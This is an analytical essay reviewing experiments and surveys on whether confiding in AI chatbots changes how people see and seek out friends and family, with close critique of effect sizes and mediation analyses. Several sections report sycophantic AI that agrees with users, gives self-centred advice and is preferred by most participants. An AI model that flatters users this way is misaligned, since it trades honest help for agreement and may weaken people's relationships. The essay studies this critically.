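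With ordinary learning, by contrast, a person's use of AI would settle at a new level. Suppose Ruth discovers that ChatGPT is better at emotional support than she thought, and goes from using it on one bad night in ten to one in three. Her experience has changed her choices, but it doesn't keep increasing her use. Anyone else who learned the same thing would end up using it just as often, whichever supporter they had tried first.

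In their August paper, Shi and colleagues define path dependence more loosely, as the influence of earlier experiences or choices on later ones. Their results are good evidence of this influence on stated choices, but not of the process in the urn, because participants gave their preference only on the first and last days of the trial. Two measurements can't show whether the change was speeding up, levelling off or already over by the second week.

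The trial mainly tested whether experience changes preference. It could show little about whether preference then changes whom people turn to, the way each draw from the urn changes the next, because the researchers told everyone to talk to ChatGPT every day. A participant who grew fonder of it on day 10 could talk for longer than five minutes on day 11, but she had the same assignment. To test the effect on later choices, researchers would have to let people choose freely each time and follow what they did for months.

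Shi and colleagues expect the effect to be stronger for AI than for human confidants because AI is always available and consistently attentive, which makes going back to unreliable humans feel harder. They want regulators to look at how users' habits change over time, partly because companies have a commercial incentive to keep people talking. These arguments are plausible, but neither study measured how hard people find it to go back. In the online experiments, it took only five minutes for people who had wanted an AI but got a stranger to become more willing to choose a stranger.

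In the urn model, talking to a person adds a ball for people, and in the online experiments that seemed to count for more than talking to an AI did. But ChatGPT, unlike Dan, is available on every bad night, so it may collect more balls even if each one counts for less. Ruth's urn, however, starts with balls from fifteen years of talking to Dan, rather than one ball of each kind. A month of good conversations with ChatGPT would therefore change her chances of turning to it next far less than it would change the chances of someone who has just moved to a new city.

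There is also some evidence that people turn to others more when they go without AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and reported seeing more people in person and feeling better supported. In about 8% of their written comments, people described turning to others for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from AI.

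These participants mostly used ChatGPT for work and information, and only about 3% of their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whom people ask for practical help than about whom they turn to with personal problems. The participants had also agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, and software blocked their access to it. Other people might find giving it up harder, and might not try.

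Zhao and colleagues found that the longer people had had a ChatGPT account, the more their loneliness fell when they stopped using AI. This suggests that using AI had not made it much harder to go back to people, because if it had, the longest users should have gained least from stopping. Two weeks after the break ended, the group that had gone without AI for longer was still less lonely than the other group and reported using AI less. However, among the 326 people who shared their usage data, the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they used ChatGPT.

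## How feeling understood by AI changes the view of friends and family

People could turn to AI more often without thinking less of their friends and family. To learn whether AI also changes those opinions, researchers have to ask people about their friends and family after they have confided in an AI. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five preregistered studies that did this with 3,075 American adults. Compared with people who had talked to a more neutral AI, those who had one conversation with a sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to make someone close to them understand their problem. In a three-week trial, people who talked to the sycophantic AI were also slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people than those who talked to the more neutral one.

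Ibrahim and colleagues cite *In defense of social friction* (2026), a commentary in *Science* by the psychologist Anat Perry, for the idea that constant affirmation may change how much understanding people regard as enough. The researchers themselves mostly measured predictions, preferences and satisfaction rather than this standard.

### Three versions of one model

All the AI systems in these studies ran on the same November 2024 version of GPT-4o. They had the same instructions about tone, formatting and conversational style, and differed only in how they treated the user's views.

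- The *sycophantic* version had standing instructions to agree with the user and support her views.
- The *neutral* version needed two steps, because language models tend to affirm people even when nobody tells them to. The model first wrote a reply without any instructions about taking sides. A second call to a model then removed whatever validating or affirming language was left.
- The *challenging* version had the neutral version's instructions plus a hidden exchange, placed in the conversation beforehand, in which the user appeared to ask for flaws and contradictions in her reasoning.

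Suppose Ruth says she is thinking of not inviting her sister to her birthday dinner. The sycophantic version might tell her she has every right to a peaceful evening. The neutral one might describe how each sister could see it, and the challenging one might ask whether she will still be glad about it in a year. Participants did not know which version they had. Ibrahim and colleagues checked samples of the conversations and participants' ratings to confirm that the versions behaved differently.

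The neutral version is a good comparison for isolating the effect of affirmation, but most people use assistants that affirm them to some degree, which probably fall between the neutral and sycophantic versions. The second step may also have deleted sentences such as "that must have hurt", which show understanding without agreeing that Ruth was right. If so, the differences below come partly from the neutral version being less comforting than usual and partly from the sycophantic one being more agreeable.

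### The support people want and the support they got

In the first study, 228 people described a personal situation they wanted advice on. The researchers randomly assigned them to rate how important it would be to get each of four kinds of support from either an AI chatbot or a particular person they would normally talk to. The four kinds were emotional support, esteem support, informational support and certainty, which meant confidence and clarity about what to do next.

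In the second study, 391 people discussed such a situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral version, then rated how much of each kind of support it had given them.

| Kind of support | Wanted more from a close person than from AI (d) | Received more from sycophantic than from neutral AI (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Informational | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.07 (not significant) |

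The two columns match closely. Compared with the neutral version, the sycophantic version gave more of the kinds of support that people want mainly from friends and family, but its information was no better.

However, nobody in the second study talked to a friend. The right-hand column compares one AI with another, so it can't show that the sycophantic version comforted anyone as well as someone close to them would have. The left-hand column shows what people want, not what they usually get. Ruth may want far more comfort from Dan than from ChatGPT and still get very little from him.

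### Expected effort after one conversation

In the third study, which comes closest to Ruth's situation, 592 people each described a problem and named the friend, partner or relative they would normally take it to. They then discussed the problem with either the sycophantic or the neutral version of the AI, and predicted how a conversation about it with the person they had named would go.

Those who had talked to the sycophantic version expected that making the person understand them would take more effort (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough (d = 0.27). If we picked one person at random from each group, there is about a 55% chance that the one from the sycophantic group would expect more effort, and about a 58% chance that they would feel more strongly that they had talked enough.

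Both effects were a little larger when the person named was a friend or family member (0.21 and 0.29) than when it was a romantic partner. How close participants felt to the person did not significantly change either effect.

Expected effort is a prediction, so Ruth may think that Dan will need a lot of background to see why her sister's remark hurt, and still not think that he ought to need less. A brief contrast effect could also produce this result, since she has just had a conversation in which she hardly needed to explain anything. Participants answered straight after the chat, so the study could not show whether the prediction lasted until they next saw the person. It also didn't test whether the prediction was accurate. Shi and colleagues found that people who feared a stranger's judgement worried less after talking to one, and a conversation with Dan might correct Ruth's expectation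 just as quickly.

It is also unclear whether the sycophantic version made friends seem harder to talk to or the neutral version made them seem easier. Someone who has just heard two sides of her problem from an AI that showed no emotion might look forward to talking to a person who knows her.

The feeling of having talked enough could matter more than the expected effort, because it gives Ruth a reason not to ring Dan at all. That may be harmless if the problem really is settled. But the second study suggests that the sycophantic version made people feel more supported without leaving them better informed. Ruth could therefore stop talking about a problem before hearing anything that would help her solve it.

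### Three weeks of conversations

For the fourth study, Ibrahim and colleagues recruited a sample that matched the US census on age, gender and ethnicity. They randomly assigned people to the sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of the AI, or to a control group without an AI. The analysis covers 1,364 people. Those with an AI had four conversations a week for three weeks, of 7 to 20 turns each. They chose from 16 topics, and the AI had no memory of earlier conversations. About 84% completed all 12 conversations.

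| What participants rated | Sycophantic group compared with neutral group | d |
|---|---|---|
| Inclination to ask close people rather than the AI for advice | 0.37 points smaller gap | 0.33 |
| How much better people understood them than the AI did | 0.13 points against 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | 5.51 against 5.70 | 0.26 |
| Time spent with others | No significant difference | −0.05 |
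| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference | −0.18 |
| Intellectual humility | No significant difference | 0.01 |

The first row shows that, on average, the sycophantic group was nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to its AI as to close friends and family. The difference from the neutral group appeared early and lasted throughout the trial. This fits the month-long trial with OpenAI, in which people who discussed personal topics with ChatGPT became more willing to confide in a chatbot. In this trial, however, both groups had personal conversations with an AI, so the topic alone can't explain the difference between them.

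Participants also came to feel slightly more understood by the AI over the weeks, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one. This is surprising, because the AI had no information about them at the start of each conversation. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, people found a warm AI less engaging over four weeks. The two results are compatible, because a person could become bored with an assistant and still feel that it understands her.

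People who feel understood by others are usually more open to having been wrong, but the sycophantic version did not make its users more open in this way (last row). There was also weak evidence that its users thought more highly of themselves relative to particular people in their lives (d = 0.14), but chance would produce a difference that large about one time in twelve.

#### The size of the difference in satisfaction

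The result most relevant to friends and family is satisfaction with social interactions. Both groups were fairly satisfied, but the sycophantic group scored 0.19 points lower on a seven-point scale. The gap would be about this size if one in five people in that group answered one point lower and everyone else answered as before.

At d = 0.26, a random member of the neutral group would be more satisfied than a random member of the sycophantic group about 57% of the time. That figure may be slightly too high because, for weekly measures, Ibrahim and colleagues divided the difference between the groups by the spread of people's averages across the trial. Averages vary less than single answers, since good and bad weeks partly cancel out, so dividing by their spread gives a larger d. If single answers had a standard deviation of 0.95 points, for example, the ordinary d would be 0.19/0.95 = 0.2,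 and the 57% would become 56%.

Nobody would notice a difference this small in any one friendship. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small effects could still matter when hundreds of millions of people use these systems. That is reasonable if the effect is real and also occurs in ordinary use, but the trial leaves room for doubt about both.

Satisfaction was a preregistered exploratory outcome, not one of the four outcomes the trial was mainly designed to test. The p-value was 0.022 after the researchers corrected for comparing the sycophantic group with more than one other group. The correction did not cover all of the many outcomes they measured, which included mood, certainty and time spent with others. Measuring more outcomes makes it more likely that at least one will differ by chance. The result is therefore a good reason to run another trial, but it is weaker evidence than if satisfaction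 had been a main outcome.

The paper reports no significant difference in how well people felt understood by others, but this result is also unclear. It gives d = −0.18 with a p-value of 0.295. If the four groups were about equal, with some 340 people in each, chance would rarely produce a difference that large, so one of the two figures may be a misprint. The trial can't rule out a small drop in how well people felt understood by those around them.

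### Which version people choose

In the last study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three versions, labelled only A, B and C, and picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic version got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. Neither the order of the conversations nor their topic made a difference.

People who chose the sycophantic version were more likely than others to say they chose it because it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging version more often cited its objectivity.

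When the psychology newsletter Techno Sapiens covered the research in *New study*, one reader commented that some toddlers go through a phase of insisting that anyone who understood their request would have to say yes. Adults may make a similar assumption. All three versions used the same underlying model and read the same messages, so the sycophantic one presumably understood people's problems no better than the others, but it agreed with people more, and they took this for understanding.

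Each conversation lasted only three turns, so the study measured first impressions. Participants could choose only between AI systems, not a friend. The result suggests that letting users choose a style would not by itself reduce sycophancy, since most would pick the flattering one. But 45.4% picked a different one, which is a large minority given how pleasant the flattering one was.

### The explanation through feeling understood

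Ibrahim and colleagues tried to explain the lower satisfaction with a mediation analysis. They proposed that it came from a smaller gap between how understood people felt by others and how understood they felt by the AI. The neutral group felt more understood by other people than by the AI by 0.56 points, compared with only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. People with a narrower gap were less satisfied with their social interactions.

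The sycophantic version narrowed the gap by 0.43 points. The paper reports an effect through the gap of −0.079 points of satisfaction, which is 41% of the total difference of 0.19. This implies that each point of narrowing went with a drop in satisfaction of about 0.18 points. After the analysis adjusted for the gap, the remaining difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that satisfaction fell because of how close the AI came to the people in participants' lives, not because of how the AI felt on its own.

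This explanation is close to what a theory of comparison would predict, but random assignment supports only its first link, from the version of the AI to the gap, and not the second, from the gap to satisfaction. *Applying causal mediation methods to clinical trial data* points out that a hidden third factor may affect both the mediator (here, the gap) and the outcome (satisfaction).

For example, a husband who is curt with his wife in the second week could both narrow her gap and lower her satisfaction. Such husbands should be equally common in both groups, so they can't explain why the groups differ in satisfaction. But they create a link between gap and satisfaction within each group, and the analysis uses that link to estimate how much of the difference the gap explains.

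#### A problem with using the gap

Another weakness of the gap is that it combines two ratings, one of how well friends understand people and one of how well the AI does. If satisfaction with friends depended only on the first rating, and AI had no influence on it, a sycophantic AI would still score higher for understanding and so narrow the gap. Within each group, people with wide gaps would tend to be those whose friends understand them well, and they would be more satisfied. Multiplying the AI's effect on the gap by the gap's link to satisfaction would then give an effect "through the gap", even though the AI had not changed anyone's satisfaction.

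This can't explain away the 0.19-point difference, which the researchers found by comparing randomly assigned groups directly, but it does make the 41% a poor guide to where the difference came from. When Ibrahim and colleagues tested feeling understood by the AI by itself, it did not explain the lower satisfaction. They take this as a sign that people compare the AI with their friends, but the result would be the same if only feeling understood by friends mattered.

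Timing is another difficulty, because participants rated how understood they felt by other people only in the first and last surveys but seem to have rated their satisfaction during the trial as well. Some of the satisfaction ratings may therefore have come before the ratings of feeling understood that are meant to explain them.

The 59% of the difference that the gap did not account for, about 0.11 points by the paper's figures, also needs an explanation. It was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.13), but that does not mean it was zero.

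Ibrahim and colleagues used the same method to explain why the sycophantic group was more inclined to seek advice from AI. Feeling understood accounted for 59% of that difference, the helpfulness of the conversations for 48% and good mood for 34%. These add up to 141% because the explanations overlap: people who felt understood by the AI also tended to find it helpful and to feel better afterwards. The method can't separate their effects, so such percentages should be read loosely.

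A better test would change the second link directly. *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* mentions double randomisation as a design that can do this. Researchers would run one experiment that varies the AI and another that varies the gap, perhaps by asking half the participants to recall a time when a friend understood them unusually well. If widening the gap this way made people more satisfied with their friends, the explanation would be much stronger.

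### Whether the AI raised the bar

The paper's abstract concludes that sycophantic AI "may quietly raise the bar against which human relationships are judged". The researchers did not measure this bar, or comparison level. They could have asked participants before and after the three weeks how hard a close friend ought to work to understand them, or how soon a friend should notice that something is wrong. They came closest in the first study, where people rated how important emotional support from a close person would be. But those people had not talked to an AI as part of the study, and the paper reports no such rating from the people who used one for three weeks.

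Lower satisfaction could mean that people's standard had risen or that their dealings with others had got worse. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the sycophantic version's advice was less considerate of others and more focused on the user. Participants also said they were more likely to act on it. If Ruth follows advice to stop answering her sister's calls, the next family lunch may be worse, and she could be less satisfied with it even though her standard hasn't changed.

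The size of the difference is another reason to doubt that a raised standard explains all of it. If people's standard is a weighted average of the support they know about, then an AI that scores 0.43 points higher for understanding raises the standard by 0.43 times the weight they give the AI. That weight would have to be about 0.44 to produce the full difference of 0.19. Twelve conversations seem unlikely to make up nearly half of someone's standard after a lifetime of talking to people. A weight of 0.18 would account for the mediated part alone, which is more believable but still high. This is only a rough check because the two scales measure different things.

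A brief contrast effect could also lower satisfaction if participants rated their social lives soon after an AI had agreed with everything they said.

#### Blaming the other person

Ibrahim and colleagues tested a rival explanation. Many participants talked about conflicts, and a sycophantic AI might have lowered their opinion of the other person involved. In an additional preregistered study of 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic version did not make participants blame the other person more, or make them worse at taking that person's perspective, than one with the neutral version.

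This seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' finding that sycophantic AI made people more certain they were right and less willing to make amends. Different comparison groups may explain the conflict, since Cheng and colleagues' non-sycophantic AI disagreed with people, while the neutral version in this study took no side.

The additional study makes it less likely that blame explains the lower satisfaction, but it covered only a single conversation. Resentment might still build up over twelve conversations in a row.

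#### How far the result applies to ordinary use

Ibrahim and colleagues deliberately wrote the 16 topics around doubtful decisions, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, because agreeing with someone about such decisions can do damage. The topics are therefore not a fair sample of what people bring to an assistant. This choice made any effect easier to detect, but the trial probably overstates the effect on someone who mostly asks for help with a cover letter and occasionally complains about her boss.

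Other features have the opposite effect. Many assistants now remember what users told them in earlier conversations, and Ibrahim and colleagues expect this could make people feel understood even without flattery. Participants were also assigned to have the conversations four times a week, whereas Ruth opens ChatGPT when she is upset and most wants someone to take her side.

In the three-week trial, people with weak social networks and people who already trusted AI advice were no more affected than others on any of the main outcomes. Satisfaction was not a main outcome, so these results don't show whether the drop in satisfaction was larger for lonely people.

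The paper's full title combines two findings in its claim that human interaction feels more effortful and less satisfying "over time". The finding about expected effort comes from the third study, in which people had a single conversation. The longer trial found a difference in satisfaction between two groups, but it didn't show that anyone's satisfaction fell from its starting level.

### The comparison with no AI

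People worry about what happens to someone who starts confiding in an AI, so the most useful comparison would be between participants who used the sycophantic AI and those who used no AI. The trial included a no-AI group, which completed only the first and last surveys and had no task in between, but the paper's main text does not report how satisfied its members were with their social interactions.

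Without that comparison, the 0.19-point difference could mean two very different things. The sycophantic version may have lowered satisfaction while the neutral one left it unchanged, or the neutral version may have raised it, perhaps by helping people see a friend's side of things, while the sycophantic one had no effect. In the second case, an agreeable assistant would fail to help people's friendships but would not threaten them. The main text also does not report satisfaction for the challenging group, which might have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

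Coverage of the trial has tended to leave out that the comparison group also spent three weeks confiding in an AI. *New study*, for example, describes those "in the AI condition" as less satisfied with their real-life interactions.

Zhao and colleagues come closest to making the missing comparison. People who gave up AI for two weeks became more satisfied with their social interactions than the one-day group, by 0.14 standard deviations, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). When the two-week group described how their social lives had changed, about 42% of the comments mentioned an improvement and about 42% mentioned little or no change.

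This only weakly supports the idea that AI makes other people less satisfying, and the cause may be different. Few of these participants had confided in ChatGPT much, so they were probably not comparing its sympathy with their friends'. They may have been more satisfied because they saw more people. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, by contrast, the two groups spent about the same amount of time with others, and the sycophantic-AI group enjoyed it slightly less.

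## Whether the change lasts and whether people withdraw from others

Ibrahim and colleagues followed people for three weeks, but many people confide in an AI assistant for months or years. A small early change in how they see their friends might fade as they get used to AI support. It might instead grow if they spend less time with other people (displacement), because their friendships would weaken and AI would look better by comparison.

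A person can tire of an AI and still withdraw from friends. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that ChatGPT's support is worth 7 to Ruth and Dan's is worth 6, and that ChatGPT's falls by 0.2 a month as the novelty wears off. If she and Dan also talk less, and his support falls by 0.3 a month as a result, then after five months ChatGPT's support is worth 6 and Dan's is worth 4.5. The gap between them has grown from 1 to 1.5, even though Ruth values ChatGPT less than she did. If Dan's support falls by only 0.1 a month, the gap closes after ten months. Researchers who find that people are tiring of an AI therefore also need to know whether those people are getting less support from their friends.

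### Getting used to a warm AI

Kirk and colleagues asked participants to rate the AI after each of 20 conversations over four weeks. After the first conversation, participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Slightly more than half of that change came from higher ratings for the colder versions. Ratings for the warmer ones fell by only about 3 points, so people get used to an AI's warmth slowly.

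Participants also felt less understood by the AI over time, with ratings falling by an average of 1.7 points a week. Ratings fell somewhat faster for the warmer versions, but these still scored about 10 points higher over the month as a whole. If AI raises people's standards by making them feel unusually well understood, this decline should weaken the effect.

After a month of talking to AI, participants rated how likely they were to seek companionship from AI in future. Adjusting for their answers at the start, those who had talked to the warmer versions scored 5.8 points higher than those who had talked to the colder ones. Those who had discussed personal matters scored 7.5 points higher than those who had debated UK policy. Both figures compare one kind of AI conversation with another, so they don't measure how much a month of talking to AI increases people's desire for AI companionship.

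Participants grew sadder about the conversations ending mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by whether their liking for the AI and this sadness rose or fell. Both rose in 45% of participants and fell in 18%. Another 14% liked the AI more without getting sadder. The remaining 23% liked it less but grew sadder about losing it, which the researchers call a signal of dependency. That label seems too strong for one question about sadness, since many people feel sad on the last day of a job they found dull. But the four groups do show that participants had very different experiences, even though the AI's appeal declined on average.

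A separate group of 1,506 people had one session and answered the question about future companionship a month or so later. By then, their answers showed no detectable difference based on which version they had talked to, so one conversation with a warm AI may have little lasting effect. The trial can't show whether the effect of a month of sessions lasts longer, because the participants who had them answered during their last session.

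The warmer versions also made no detectable difference to what the researchers call social health, which combines loneliness and connection to friends and relatives. The estimate favoured the warmer versions by 0.04 standard deviations, and the data were consistent with a harm of at most about 0.02. But people in both groups talked to an AI for only five to ten minutes a day, too little to take much time away from friends.

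### Why feeling understood fell in one trial and rose in another

People in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial came to feel more understood by the AI over three weeks, while those in Kirk and colleagues' study came to feel less understood. The topics might explain some of this difference. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants always discussed personal decisions, while half of Kirk and colleagues' participants debated policy with an AI that argued for one side. But topics can't explain all of it, because perceived understanding also fell among the participants in Kirk and colleagues' study who discussed personal matters.

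A better explanation may be what each AI did to seem understanding. The warmer versions in the UK trial joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have had experiences, which people may find appealing in the first week but insincere by the third. Ibrahim and colleagues' sycophantic version agreed with whatever the user had just said, so it had something new to agree with each time. The two approaches differ in degree, since the method that made the UK model warmer also made it more sycophantic in tests.

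The trials differed in other ways too. The UK participants talked to their AI every weekday, which could have made them tired of it, and the researchers' measure of understanding included feeling connected to the AI, which may fade faster than feeling understood. The researchers also used a smaller model. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) describes two earlier studies that suggest the model matters. In one, people had seven short conversations with the chatbot Mitsuku and came to like it less and confide in it less over three weeks. In the other, a five-week experiment with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Pi, people grew more attached.

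I'd guess that the effect of an assistant's agreement wears off more slowly than the effect of its warmth, but an experiment that varied the two separately for a month or more would be better evidence. If the guess is right, an assistant could keep affecting how Ruth sees Dan long after she has stopped finding it charming.

### Trials with a comparison group that did something else

Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 adults either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in how they thought the daily task had affected their relationships. The two groups also scored about the same on a scale that includes questions about how pleased people are with their friendships and relatives.

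This is close to the no-AI comparison missing from Ibrahim and colleagues' main results. But with about 77 people in each group, the trial would have only a little more than a one-in-three chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.26, the size Ibrahim and colleagues found for satisfaction.

After one and two weeks, the Replika group reported a stronger desire than the word-game group for someone to talk to, support or company "right now" (about 1.9 against 1.5 on a five-point scale). This is some evidence against withdrawal, because if Replika had satisfied their need for company, they should have wanted it less. Talking to Replika may have reminded them of what they were missing, or they may have wanted more of Replika itself, since the questions were not limited to human company. The difference was gone by the end of the third week.

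Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the 65 people in the Replika group who replied said they had used it again, and only six were still using it. In the other group, 62% had kept playing word games. People who choose to download a companion app may well be different.

Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger, mostly positive effects on their relationships with friends and family, but they scored no better or worse on the social health scale. They may have credited Replika with benefits that were too small to measure or did not exist.

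In the University of British Columbia trial, students texted another student, texted a chatbot called Sam that was designed to be an ideal friend, or kept a journal. The trial lasted two weeks and involved 296 first-semester students, according to UBC News. Li notes in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* that the researchers preregistered the study. Students who texted another student became less lonely. Those who texted Sam did not, although they were in a less negative mood after talking to it than students were after writing in their journals.

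This finding seems to conflict with the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues in which an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as another person did. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) reports that the relief came through feeling heard. The two findings can both be true if the relief is real but brief. Li told 404 Media that people feel better when researchers ask them straight after a conversation. Feeling better every evening does not necessarily make someone less lonely after two weeks.

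There is some evidence of longer benefits. De Freitas cites a six-week study in which people who used an AI companion became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than people who got nothing. Comparing the AI with nothing makes it look better than comparing it with a journal does, because any pleasant daily task may help a little.

Sam did not make students lonelier, so this trial shows no sign of withdrawal either. It does suggest that people who withdrew could lose something a chatbot doesn't replace, even if it improved their mood. Ruth loses nothing if she texts ChatGPT instead of watching television, but she may if she texts it instead of Dan.

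### Why larger trials did find an effect

Two larger trials did find changes in contact with other people. The table sets them beside the smaller ones and the UK trial.

| Trial | Comparison | Length | Loneliness and contact with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Warmer AI against colder AI | 4 weeks | No significant difference |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika against word games | 3 weeks | No significant difference in loneliness |
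| Li | Chatbot against a journal | 2 weeks | No difference in loneliness |
| Fréget and colleagues | Daily personal AI conversations against carrying on as usual | 4 weeks | Lonelier, with more dinners alone |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks without AI against one day | 2 weeks | Less lonely without AI, with more in-person contact |

These results are compatible if the true effect is small. A trial with 77 people in each group has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is about d = 0.45 or more. The French trial, with more than 12,000 people, could detect a difference of about 0.05. Zhao and colleagues found a loneliness effect of 0.10, which the smaller trials would nearly always have missed. A few weeks of AI use probably reduces contact with other people a little, at least for some kinds of use.

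Zhao and colleagues also surveyed people daily. The group that gave up AI for two weeks reported seeing more people each day than the other group, and the gap widened over that time. They did not work longer or shorter hours. Some asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking an AI. It may take a week or so to get back into the habit of asking other people.

AI can displace contact with other people even if nobody uses it for emotional support or comes to expect more from friends and family. Ruth might once have rung Dan to ask why her boiler was making a noise, and ended up talking about her sister. If she asks ChatGPT instead, they don't have that conversation, and she may drift away from Dan even though she thinks as highly of him as before.

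Dropout makes this result less certain. About 14% of the two-week group missed the final survey, compared with 26% of the one-day group, perhaps because the researchers offered the two-week group $80 for giving up AI and the others less than $6. They found similar effects after adjusting for the difference, but they couldn't adjust for reasons for dropping out that they didn't measure. The participants also knew what they had given up, and some may have made a special effort to see people.

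### Studies that lasted a year

Trials lasting a few weeks can't show gradual change, so researchers have also followed people who chose how much to use AI. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries four times over a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*.

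The results depended on the measure of loneliness. With a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots later became lonelier. With a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

Both results could be right. A single question may reflect how someone feels this month, while a broad measure changes more slowly and may take more than a year to shift. But answers to a single question also vary more by chance, and Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory.

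As with the early internet studies, something else could have caused both changes. A woman whose marriage is failing might start confiding in a chatbot in March and feel lonely in June, after her husband has moved out. Folk made a similar point to 404 Media, warning against calling the pattern a "spiral", although he thinks chatbots may be a kind of "social junk food".

#### Character.AI users a year later

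In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively reported spending less time with others in person (β = −0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. On its own, a β of that size would account for about 3% of the variation in time spent with others.

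The main weakness is that the researchers asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, alongside questions about current chatbot use. Although the study lasted a year, it therefore links the two only at a single point in time. Someone who works nights, for example, may see few people and talk to chatbots because of it. Without knowing how much contact people had at the start, we can't tell whether it fell.

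Zhang and colleagues found that heavier use at the first survey did not directly predict lower well-being a year later, once they accounted for earlier well-being and use at the second survey. They also replaced use at the second survey with estimates of use at points between the two surveys. Estimates for points closer to the first survey had a weaker link with later well-being. This could be because people turned to chatbots when they were unhappy, or because only recent use did harm.

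There is better evidence that isolation can come before chatbot use. In an earlier survey of Character.AI users by some of the same researchers, people with smaller social networks were more likely to use chatbots mainly for company. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* reports that confiding in chatbots was associated with worse outcomes, whereas confiding in people is usually associated with better ones. That might mean chatbots are bad confidants, or that people with worse troubles have more to confide. In a survey of 404 regular users of companion chatbots by Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness, but the size of users' social networks did.

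Of the 439 people who answered the year-long study's second survey, 108, or about a quarter, had stopped using Character.AI. Among the other 331, the number who described their relationship with chatbots in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. The heaviest users at the start were more likely to continue but less likely to answer the second survey, so the results may understate what happens to them.

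#### Replika users on Reddit

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared people's Reddit posts in the year before and the year after they first posted in a forum about Replika. The study matched 1,984 Replika users with people who posted about assistants such as ChatGPT, about voice assistants such as Alexa, or about neither. The matching accounted for how often people posted, which words they used and how much distress they had expressed beforehand. In the year after that first post, Replika users' posts contained more signs of loneliness and suicidal thoughts than posts from any of the three comparison groups.

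Signs of loneliness barely changed on average among Replika users (0.03), but clearly fell in the comparison groups (between −0.30 and −0.47). Most of the gap seems to come from the comparison groups becoming less lonely, rather than from Replika users becoming lonelier.

Matching may have produced some of this. To find people similar to Replika users, the researchers had to pick people who had also had a lonely year. People picked for having an unusually bad year tend to have a better one next, because most bad spells end. People who seek out an AI companion may have troubles that last longer, in which case their loneliness would have persisted without Replika. Or they might have recovered if Replika had not made it easier to stay at home.

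Dating the change from someone's first forum post is also a problem, because a person could use Replika happily for a year and post only when something goes wrong. Some presumably did so when the company removed erotic role-play, which distressed many users. Anyone who joins a forum about AI companions will also probably write more about loneliness, even if their life has not changed.

Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 users of companion apps. One no longer saw the need for friends and said, "I feel like Replika is enough for me." She had tried to spend more time with people, but kept ending up in bed, chatting with Replika. In HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, the researcher Talayeh Aledavood says that AI support "quietly raises the perceived cost of human relationships" and that people eventually stop reaching out.

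This resembles the extra effort that Ibrahim and colleagues' participants expected after one conversation with a sycophantic AI. The interviews show that some people experience it in their own lives, but not how common it is, because the researchers recruited people who already used companion apps, mostly through communities devoted to those apps. The Reddit posts don't show how common it is either, because they don't record how often anyone saw a friend.

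### Whether people lose practice

People who withdraw from friends could also lose practice at friendship, which would lead them to withdraw further. People learn to ask for help tactfully, notice when a friend is tired, and make up after a row mainly by doing these things. If Ruth takes every quarrel to ChatGPT for five years, she may get worse at talking about them with Dan. Their talks would become more awkward, so she would have fewer of them. She would be right to expect talking to him to take more effort, whereas if that expectation came from a contrast effect, she would be mistaken.

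People do seem to get less practice at supporting and confiding in others when they talk to an AI instead of a person. In the University of British Columbia trial, students were more likely to return empathy when it came from a person than from the chatbot. Li told UBC News that people can get a lot from a chatbot but never have the chance to give something back. Participants in Shi and colleagues' experiments learned by confiding in people that others were less judgemental than they had feared, and someone who rarely confides in people has fewer chances to learn this.

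None of this shows that anyone's skills get worse. To test that, researchers could record people talking to a friend about a disagreement before and after several months of using AI, or ask the friends whether the AI users have become worse listeners. The trials in the table did neither. Guingrich and Graziano asked people about their own social competence at the start and end, but left the answers out of their main comparison of the two groups. According to De Freitas, the strongest studies on whether AI companions harm social skills or replace socialising had no comparison group without AI.

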